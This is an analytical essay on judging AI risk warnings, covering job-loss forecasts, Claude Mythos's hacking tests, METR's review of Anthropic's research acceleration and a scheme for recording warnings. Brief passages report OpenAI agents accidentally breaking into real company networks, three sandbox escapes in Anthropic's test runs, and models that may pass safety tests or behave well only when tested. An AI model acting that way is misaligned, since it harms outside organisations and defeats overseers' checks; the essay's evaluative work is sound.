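The unemployment rate is also a poor measure of the other half of the forecast, because a graduate who can't find an office job and works in a café counts as employed. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would have produced. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

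They cautioned that high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing supports this explanation, because white-collar employment started falling only months after ChatGPT appeared, when AI could do far less office work than it can now. Their figures for junior jobs are more direct evidence of an effect from AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while it had hardly changed in the economy as a whole. Amodei's forecast implies this pattern, but the drop is much smaller than the loss of half that he forecast.

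Some of the evidence against him comes from his own company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Peter McCrory found no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks Claude often automates than among other workers. McCrory did see weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI. He contradicted his chief executive in public, which is some evidence of independence, although a calm message about jobs may also have suited a company that was about to sell shares.

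Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They found that real wage growth had slowed in the occupations that used AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. The slowdown was worst for low-paid service workers, and there was no significant effect on top earners. If they are right, AI is already hurting some workers, but mostly through slower wage growth rather than the job losses that Amodei described.

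#### Why the verdict is still open

The window for Amodei's forecast runs from May 2026 to May 2030, and only about six months of it have passed. The fastest version, with mass unemployment after one year, was wrong, but the slower versions are still possible.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's in-house institute, modelled three paths to 2030. They attached no probabilities to them. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, gives the unemployment rates for the two faster ones:

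| Scenario | Output in 2030, compared with no AI | Unemployment in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | 0.1 points higher than without AI |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | 4.6% |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Nearly 12% |

Almost all of the difference between the three paths appears after 2027, so today's figures are about equally likely under each and provide little evidence about which one the economy is on.

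The model gives less support to Amodei's range of 10–20%. Unemployment reaches 10% only in the extreme scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and it doesn't come close to 20% in any scenario. But the model leaves out some things that could push unemployment higher, such as further job losses when unemployed people spend less.

#### What would settle it

Several things need deciding now, before anyone knows which choice favours which side:

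1. **Unemployment.** The forecast comes true if the American rate reaches 10% for, say, three months in a row before June 2030. People who have given up looking for work need a separate count.
2. **Entry-level jobs.** Nobody has an agreed count of these. One possible substitute is the number of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with May 2025. A fall of half would confirm the forecast, while a fall of 15% would be a close call at best.
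3. **The cause.** Unemployment also reached 10% in 2009, after a financial crisis. To blame AI, researchers would need to find that the losses were concentrated in exposed jobs.

If the thresholds are not met, the numerical forecast will have been a false alarm, but we still won't know whether Amodei was badly calibrated, because he gave no probability. The May 2025 forecast should also be judged as he made it, whichever of his later statements proves more accurate. Lichtenberg notes that by May 2026 Amodei was saying that workers whose jobs are 90% automated might become ten times as productive, and that a month later he was again warning of lasting job losses.

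McCrory's forecast can be tested sooner. He wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". The company warned that these abilities would soon spread to less careful people, and that the results "could be severe" for economies, public safety and national security. It gave no probability or exact date for that harm.

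Anthropic opened the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems first. It offered them up to $100 million in free credits. It also gained publicity and a list of likely customers, who would pay $25 to $125 per million tokens (pieces of text) once the credits ran out.

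#### The outside tests

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had been giving models similar hacking tests since 2023. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that this let the institute compare Mythos like for like with earlier systems. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

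The Institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

A month later, the Institute tested a newer version of Mythos. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that the newer version finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts per version, a gap of three or more successes on the first simulation would appear about a quarter of the time even if both versions had a 45% chance of finishing it. Completing the second simulation for the first time is better evidence of progress.

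These tests support Anthropic's claim that the model was dangerous in the wrong hands, but the simulated networks had no staff defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The Institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems that it already had access to, but the Institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

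#### The sceptics

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Other sceptics reproduced some of its findings with other models. Their results cast doubt on how special Mythos was, although a flaw is easier to find once somebody has shown that it exists. If ordinary models can find these flaws too, the danger is more widespread than Anthropic suggested.

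The Institute's results partly support the sceptics. UC Today reports that Mythos performed about as well as OpenAI's leading models and Anthropic's earlier ones on the Institute's easier isolated tasks. Its advantage appeared mainly in attacks that required many steps in sequence.

The commercial release followed in June, only two months after the announcement. Anthropic had written in April that it eventually wanted to sell models of this class widely, once it had safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs. In October it was still limiting the most advanced hacking abilities to security professionals who applied for them. Both facts count against the cynical reading that Anthropic stopped treating the model as dangerous once it could make money from it, though a warning followed by a release does look a little like GPT-2. Whether the safeguards work well enough is a separate question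 from whether the model can hack.

#### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. OpenBSD's developers have fixed one that was 27 years old in their security-focused system. For many flaws that nobody had yet fixed, Anthropic took the easy and useful step of publishing a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that hides the details now but will let outsiders confirm later that the company had them in April.

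Repairs have been slow. Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, relayed Anthropic's figures for May 22: it had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had fixed 97. The security firm VulnCheck counted again five months after the launch:

| Status | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings claimed by Anthropic | 26,153 |
| Listed in its public ledger | 2,736 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, with no confirmed fix | 2,096 |
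| Withdrawn | 245 |
| Fixed | 202 |
| Apparently not yet reported | 191 |
| Duplicates | 2 |

More reports had been withdrawn than fixed, which suggests that a raw count of findings overstates the number of flaws that matter. But a withdrawn report isn't always mistaken, and maintainers may deal with easy cases first. Anthropic explained in May that security researchers normally wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, so public figures lag behind discoveries. This was a good explanation in May, but it was weaker by September because the 90 days had passed for everything Anthropic had reported by May 22.

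#### What a quiet year would mean

If no major attack with AI of this kind happens by April 2027, Anthropic could say defenders patched the flaws in time, and its critics could say there was never much danger.

Few fixes have been confirmed, so it is hard to argue that patching is the main reason for the relative lack of attacks. With 2,096 reported flaws still unfixed, a capable attacker would have had many to choose from. But the ledger covers open-source software, and companies such as Apple and Microsoft may have fixed many more flaws in their own products. Maintainers may also have fixed the worst flaws first. If few criminals have had access to a model this capable, the lack of attacks could be due to restricted access rather than patching.

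The better test will come when anyone can download models as capable as Mythos. If attacks on unpatched software don't increase within about a year, Anthropic's forecast of severe harm will look exaggerated. If they increase mainly against organisations that didn't install the patches, the warning will look true and useful.

In April, Anthropic said that AI hacking abilities would soon spread. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked other companies, breaking into real networks rather than simulated ones. The break-ins were accidents, so they are weak evidence of how often criminals will try the same thing.

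The claim about the model's abilities was true, though some of the publicity exaggerated its lead over other models. The forecast of severe harm cannot yet be judged true or false.

### What went with accuracy

| Warning | What AI could do | What harm followed | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Write text that people found credible | No known large-scale misuse | False alarm about the model; early about the technology |
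| Election deepfakes | Make convincing fakes cheaply | Some deceived voters; no sign of a changed national result | Largely a false alarm for 2024 |
| Entry-level jobs | Do many office tasks, but rarely a whole job | Weaker hiring of young workers; unemployment at 4.0% | Not yet decidable |
| Claude Mythos | Find serious flaws and carry out long simulated attacks | Break-ins by other models during tests | True about the ability; not yet decidable about the harm |

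The people who gave these warnings were mostly right about what AI could do and less reliable about what would happen as a result. One reason is that harm takes several more steps. Someone has to want to misuse the technology, it has to work better than the methods they already have, and the defences have to fail. Spammers and political liars already had cheap methods, so GPT-2 and deepfakes changed less than people expected. Employers also need time to reorganise work, even when an AI model can do much of it.

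The best-supported claim was about Mythos, a model that already existed, and a government body with its own tests could check the claim within days. Outside researchers also tested GPT-2, but they could show only that people might misuse it, because testing a model can't show how many people will.

The more precise warnings were not more accurate. Amodei's jobs forecast has the clearest figures and is so far the furthest from the data. But because its figures are clear, anyone will be able to judge it in 2030, whereas a claim such as "could be severe" may never be testable. It would be unfair to treat his forecast as worse than a vague one just because its errors are easier to see.

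The speakers' interests don't separate the cases either, since OpenAI, the Forum's partners and Anthropic all had something to gain.

Four cases are far too few to establish any of this. Suppose two warnings are true and two are false, and someone compares them on ten features unrelated to accuracy, each present or absent at random. There is a 48% chance that at least one feature will appear in both true warnings and neither false one.

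The cases are not independent or typical either. Amodei and Jack Clark helped write the GPT-2 announcement and later helped found Anthropic, so three of the four warnings come partly from the same people. All four became famous, and forgotten warnings may have a different record. A fairer sample would include forecasts that nothing would go wrong, because those can fail too.

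## Criteria for assessing an AI risk warning today

No single feature separated the accurate AI warnings from the others, so anyone assessing a new one has to ask several questions. Two earlier lists of questions are a useful start, but neither works well for judging experts who have money at stake.

### Two existing lists

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree. He described five kinds of evidence:

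1. The arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other.
2. How many other experts agree with each of them.
3. What people who can judge expertise think of them, including their credentials.
4. Their interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

Goldman rightly counted an expert's interests as one kind of evidence among several, not as a reason to stop listening. He was especially hopeful about track records, because a layperson can check some predictions without understanding how the expert made them. For example, anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer predicted.

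His list is less helpful when nearly everyone has something to gain or lose. Evidence of bias is most useful if one expert is biased and the other isn't, but an Anthropic researcher who warns about AI and an investor who calls the danger nonsense may both have a financial stake in the answer. The people who could vouch for either of them often depend on the same companies for jobs or access. A company can also pay staff to prepare quick, polished replies to critics. Nobody has a track record of predicting what happens when AI systems build their successors, as astronomers do for eclipses after thousands of predictions.

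In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, both former White House security officials, describe seven disasters that happened after officials wrongly ignored an expert's warning. They then apply the lessons to people warning about future dangers, including AI. Their "Cassandra Coefficient" covers the warning, the person who gives it, the officials who must act on it and the critics who reject it. They were right to include the officials, who may ignore a good warning because nobody is clearly responsible for acting or because nothing like the predicted disaster has ever happened.

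Their method is weak because all seven warnings it draws on came true, so it doesn't show how common the same traits are among failed warnings. Suppose all seven experts relied on data, but so did 70% of the people whose warnings failed. Relying on data would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.7, or about 1.4. One of the seven, the bank analyst Meredith Whitney, was right about Citigroup before the financial crisis, but in late 2010 she wrongly predicted 50 to 100 sizeable defaults by American cities and states, worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

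Clarke and Eddy also ask whether critics have a personal or professional investment in rejecting the warning, but they have no matching question about the person who gives it. That omission makes sense for an engineer whom everyone ignores, but much less sense for the head of a trillion-dollar company.

### Eight questions

1. What exactly does the speaker claim? Baruch Fischhoff found that people misremember even their own forecasts, and journalists added dates and demands to the warnings of June 2026. It is best to read the original and note what is missing, such as a probability or a date.
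2. What does the speaker gain if people believe it? Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero found that tobacco industry ties strongly predicted whether a review would call passive smoking harmless. The question is about the particular claim, since a company may gain from one warning and lose from another.
3. Would the speaker say it even if it were false? Paul Milgrom showed that a message which is equally likely either way tells the listener nothing. Robert McNamara's denial of the missile gap was informative because it embarrassed his own president.
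4. What can outsiders check? Satellite photographs settled the argument over the missile gap, and a British government institute could test Claude Mythos within days.
5. Do people with opposite interests agree? The 1988 panel that confirmed ozone loss included a scientist from DuPont, which was still resisting steep cuts in CFCs. Such agreement is worth more than agreement among colleagues who have all read the same internal report.
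6. What did the warning cost the speaker? By the standard of Michael Spence's model, Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement promise is good evidence of sincerity, but adding a name to an online statement usually isn't.
7. How accurate were the speaker's earlier forecasts? In tournaments run by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, about 70% of the top forecasters in one year were still at the top the next year, so accuracy is partly a lasting skill. If a speaker has no record, Allan Mazur's finding that scientists' warnings proved true more often than campaigners' is a rough substitute.
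8. What would acting on the warning cost if it is false? In 1976, storing the swine flu vaccine instead of giving it to everyone would have avoided the side effects. The cheapest precaution that would still work is often the one to compare.

Adding the answers up into a score would be a mistake. The speaker's gains, sacrifices and record matter only for the parts of a warning that listeners have to take on trust. If outsiders can measure the hazard themselves, it matters little who raised it. When nobody can tell whether a warning is true, the burden of acting on it may settle what to do, though it has no bearing on whether the warning is true.

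A forecaster's record also helps less in judging predictions about distant events than it seems to. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the short-term predictions from its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. People who had predicted the near future more accurately were no more or less worried about extinction than those who had been less accurate. Both the experts and the top forecasters had underestimated AI progress. For example, both groups gave AI less than a one in ten chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

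### The same questions for reassurances

People who say that AI is safe should have to answer the same questions. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic reported that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. It was selling that model, so it had a reason to say this whether or not it was true.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument using some unpublished material (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic was therefore in a similar position to the saccharin makers in 1977,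 who were right before they had good evidence.

Wrongly believing a reassurance has different consequences from wrongly believing a warning, because it can expose the listener to the harm itself. If a precaution is worth taking at any risk above 2%, a listener whose estimate falls from 10% to 5% after a reassurance should worry less but still take the precaution.

Many reassurances are also too vague to check. When Jensen Huang says he has never worried about AI, no event could prove him wrong. In July 2026, Peter McCrory forecast that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment within a year. That forecast is much more useful because it could turn out to be wrong.

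### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR returned to Anthropic in August 2026, with far better access, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on this for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal benchmark scores, computing use and staff numbers, but did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

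#### The estimate

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, meaning those a program or another model can grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that the company had apparently made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years before.

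The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Here is how the estimated acceleration depends on the analysis:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing Anthropic's scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.1 times there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR thought most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Someone who saw only the public evidence could therefore reasonably believe the change was much smaller. METR's confidence in "about twice" depends partly on evidence it was not allowed to publish.

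Anthropic's own staff gave a much higher number in informal polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, with good reason. In its own trial of early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they thought it was making them faster. Today's models are far better, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed.

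The two figures could both be right, because they measure different things. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. A model's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
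2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery requires four times as much work, and tripling it requires nine times as much.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more work as time goes on, perhaps ten times as much as before.

This shows that a twelvefold speed-up for researchers is compatible with a doubling of overall progress. It doesn't confirm the staff's figure, since different assumptions would give a different result.

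#### The cause

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers work faster will also buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting that growth separately brings AI's share below 50%.

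Part of this dispute is about definitions. If Anthropic bought more computers because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused that growth too. But the difference matters for policy, because Tadepalli's figure makes limits on research computing look like an effective way to slow AI progress.

#### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to tell readers when a redaction affected its conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, including estimates of progress in methods and details of possible bottlenecks.

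Anthropic's reason is plausible, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would work against slowing it down. But the redactions also protect the company's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote to a House of Commons committee on December 4 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not hand over the full report. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Fear of helping rivals is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. Mowshowitz (2026) recommended in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the US Congress use a subpoena.

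#### The earlier report

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one. The public version described a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

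The number 2 matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, the company reaches it if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold. In an amended share filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

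A company about to sell shares should want investors to think that its AI is rapidly building better AI, so the sales argument implies that Anthropic would overstate the acceleration. Instead, its public report made the acceleration look smaller than the private one did. Anthropic may have wanted to stay below its own threshold, or its staff may have been cautious about an uncertain number. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was consistent with the private central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to 2.

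METR's work therefore answered a question that no outsider could have answered from the public report, but it could not determine whether faster progress will end in disaster. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Good scores on safety tests may only show that a model has learned to pass them.

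### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. It has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, and the companies have supplied access and free use of their models. This creates a much smaller conflict of interest than a fee would, but METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Its donors may also care more than most people about AI risk, so METR may face pressure to overstate risks as well as to understate them.

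Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the sensible standard that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially. The terms of an evaluator's contract matter too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review, which was based only on the company's internal risk report, though it made no redactions. If a company can block publication, readers can't know whether the reviews they see are a fair sample. An evaluator should at least be free to announce that its report was blocked.

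The company also controls what the evaluator looks at. Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result, but the check would have tested one of the company's most important claims about itself.

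Anthropic has begun early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluations. Hugging Face distributes open models that compete with Claude, and its co-founder Thomas Wolf signed the statement calling Anthropic unsafe. An evaluator with reasons to find fault would be useful alongside one that wants to be invited back, especially if their findings agreed.

### What disclosing a conflict does

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it, but Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) found that this can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, students guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers who had a closer look sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. These were the averages, rounded to the nearest dollar:

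| Advisers' incentive | Advice | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| A high guess, kept secret | $20 | $17 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Students who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, which more than offset the larger discount. The students earned less than when the conflict was secret, and the advisers earned more. Cain and his colleagues suggest that some advisers exaggerated to make up for the expected discount, and that others felt free to mislead people who had been fairly warned.

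The students had no other source of advice and couldn't inspect the jar, and the advisers had no reputation to lose. Public warnings about AI differ in all three respects, so disclosure may work better there. But a disclosure such as "the author holds shares in Anthropic" doesn't tell readers how much to adjust for the conflict, or even in which direction. Disclosure is more useful when somebody without the conflict also checks the work. When a member of METR's team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, METR disclosed the offer and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

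### Whistleblowers and disclosure laws

Companies won't volunteer some kinds of evidence, so outsiders also depend on employees who are free to speak. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, protects AI employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks from retaliation when they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or to managers. The law does not cover a social media thread, and Jacob Coxon probably would not have qualified anyway because he worked on pretraining. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but mainly for reporting suspected violations of the law, and building dangerous AI may be legal.

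Better protection for employees would make each of their warnings a weaker signal of sincerity, because they would be risking less. It would still be worthwhile, since protected employees can bring documents and describe specific events, which are better evidence than a sacrifice.

Senate Bill 53 also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. It prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The prohibition covers warnings as well as reassurances, though a claim that something "could" happen would be almost impossible to prove false. Developers may redact the published documents, but they must describe the redactions and keep the originals for five years. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which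 is tiny for a company worth over a trillion dollars.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. METR's January guide for laboratory staff also covers New York's RAISE Act and a bill in Illinois. None of these rules would have forced Anthropic to publish the evidence it removed from METR's assessment.

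### Two warnings compared

The claim that AI is speeding up AI research is based partly on measurements. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate, based on judgement, that there is more than a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade. He also said that current models pose little risk.

| Question | AI is speeding up AI research | Extinction risk above 10% within a decade |
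|---|---|---|
| What is the claim? | Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI | A harm, a minimum probability and a deadline, but no agreed mechanism or conditions |
| Who gains? | Anthropic impresses investors but invites regulation | Hubinger may gain respect and influence; his employer may lose investors |
| Would they say it if it were false? | Anthropic might; METR has less reason to | Probably not, since it was awkward for his employer before a share sale |
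| What can outsiders check? | The benchmark trend, but not the redacted evidence | Only earlier steps, such as whether misalignment grows |
| Do opponents agree? | Tadepalli accepts the speed-up and disputes the cause | Coxon agrees about the danger; many researchers give lower figures |
| What did it cost? | METR risked some future access | Perhaps some goodwill; he kept his job |
| Is there a record? | A few forecasts that can be scored | Nobody can have a record on extinction |
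| What if it is false? | Some needless oversight of AI research | Little for better testing, a great deal for a long halt |

Readers can be fairly confident that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, but much less sure by how much or why. They can already compare METR's estimate of the speed-up with two others that Mowshowitz mentions. One outside researcher had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and Anthropic published its own estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's. Anthropic's minimum fits METR's central estimate better, although METR's range includes 1.3.

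Hubinger's estimate is good evidence that a well-informed person is sincerely afraid, but weaker evidence about what will happen. Nobody can look up how he got from the behaviour of current models to "above 10%", and another expert with the same information could honestly say 1%. His figure is also a stronger claim than the median of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, because the survey question had no ten-year limit and included permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

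Evidence for the first claim only weakly supports the second. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Neither outcome is the same as extinction. In the earlier three-step example, increasing the chance that models train their successors from 60% to 90% raises the chance of extinction only from 6% to 9%.

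People who disagree about Hubinger's estimate can still agree on some precautions. Suppose extinction would do 1,000 units of harm, and a programme of independent testing would do 1 unit but halve the risk. The testing is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.2%, so even someone who puts the risk at 1% should support it. A long halt that also halved the risk but did 40 units of harm would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 8%. Hubinger's estimate would justify the halt, but the survey's median would not. These harm figures are invented, and people disagree about the real ones as much as they do about the probability.

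### How to record a warning

A warning is easiest to judge fairly if somebody writes down the rules before the outcome is known. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's warning of June 2026 needs this more than most, because it has no probability or date. This is one way to record it:

| Entry | What to write | For Favaro and Clark's warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The exact words, with the source and any definitions the judge will need | "The rare occurrences of misalignment present in today's models could compound" until people lose control, from *When AI builds itself*, June 4, 2026. Losing control means that a developer tries to stop an AI system and still can't after a week |
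| Probability | The speaker's own number, or "none" | None for the harm. Clark separately gave over 60% for a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 |
| Date | The speaker's deadline, or a date for review | None. Review at the end of 2028, and again two years after a model first fully trains its successor |
| Conditions | What must happen first, and what would prevent the harm | Models build their successors, and developers don't find a way to stop flaws from growing |
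| Early signs | Something measurable that sceptics would not expect | Serious misaligned acts become more common in each generation on the same tests |
| Heeding | The action that would make the outcome a poor test | The leading developers verifiably limit how far models build their successors. A pledge or an essay doesn't count |
| Judges | Named people and a way to replace them | Three people with no shares or jobs in AI companies: one chosen by Favaro and Clark, one by a critic, and one by the other two judges |

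The definition of losing control and the review dates are additions, and the record should mark them as such. If Favaro and Clark object, they can supply better ones now, but it would be unfair to let them or their critics do so in 2029.

The early signs are the hardest entry to get right. Anthropic found three escapes in more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests, which could serve as a baseline. Because three is so few, a later generation would need about ten escapes in as many runs before the probability of seeing such a rise by chance fell below 5%. The tests also have to stay the same and remain secret, or developers may train their models to pass them. A model that can detect tests might behave well only during them, so the judges should also count incidents in ordinary use.

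The record should also list the possible verdicts. The judges should call the warning a false alarm if misalignment becomes rarer without special limits over a fixed period, such as three generations of self-built models. If misalignment becomes more common but nobody loses control, they should say that the mechanism was right but the harm has not followed. If no model has trained its successor by the end of 2028, the warning is still untested, although Clark's separate forecast will have been wrong.

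Some of the evidence will be confidential and could disappear before anyone needs it. Anthropic has already addressed this problem for the software flaws that Claude Mythos found. It could publish a cryptographic hash of METR's unredacted assessment today and leave a sealed copy with a government institute. Rivals would learn nothing from the hash, but in 2029 the judges could use it to confirm that they were reading the document METR wrote in 2026.
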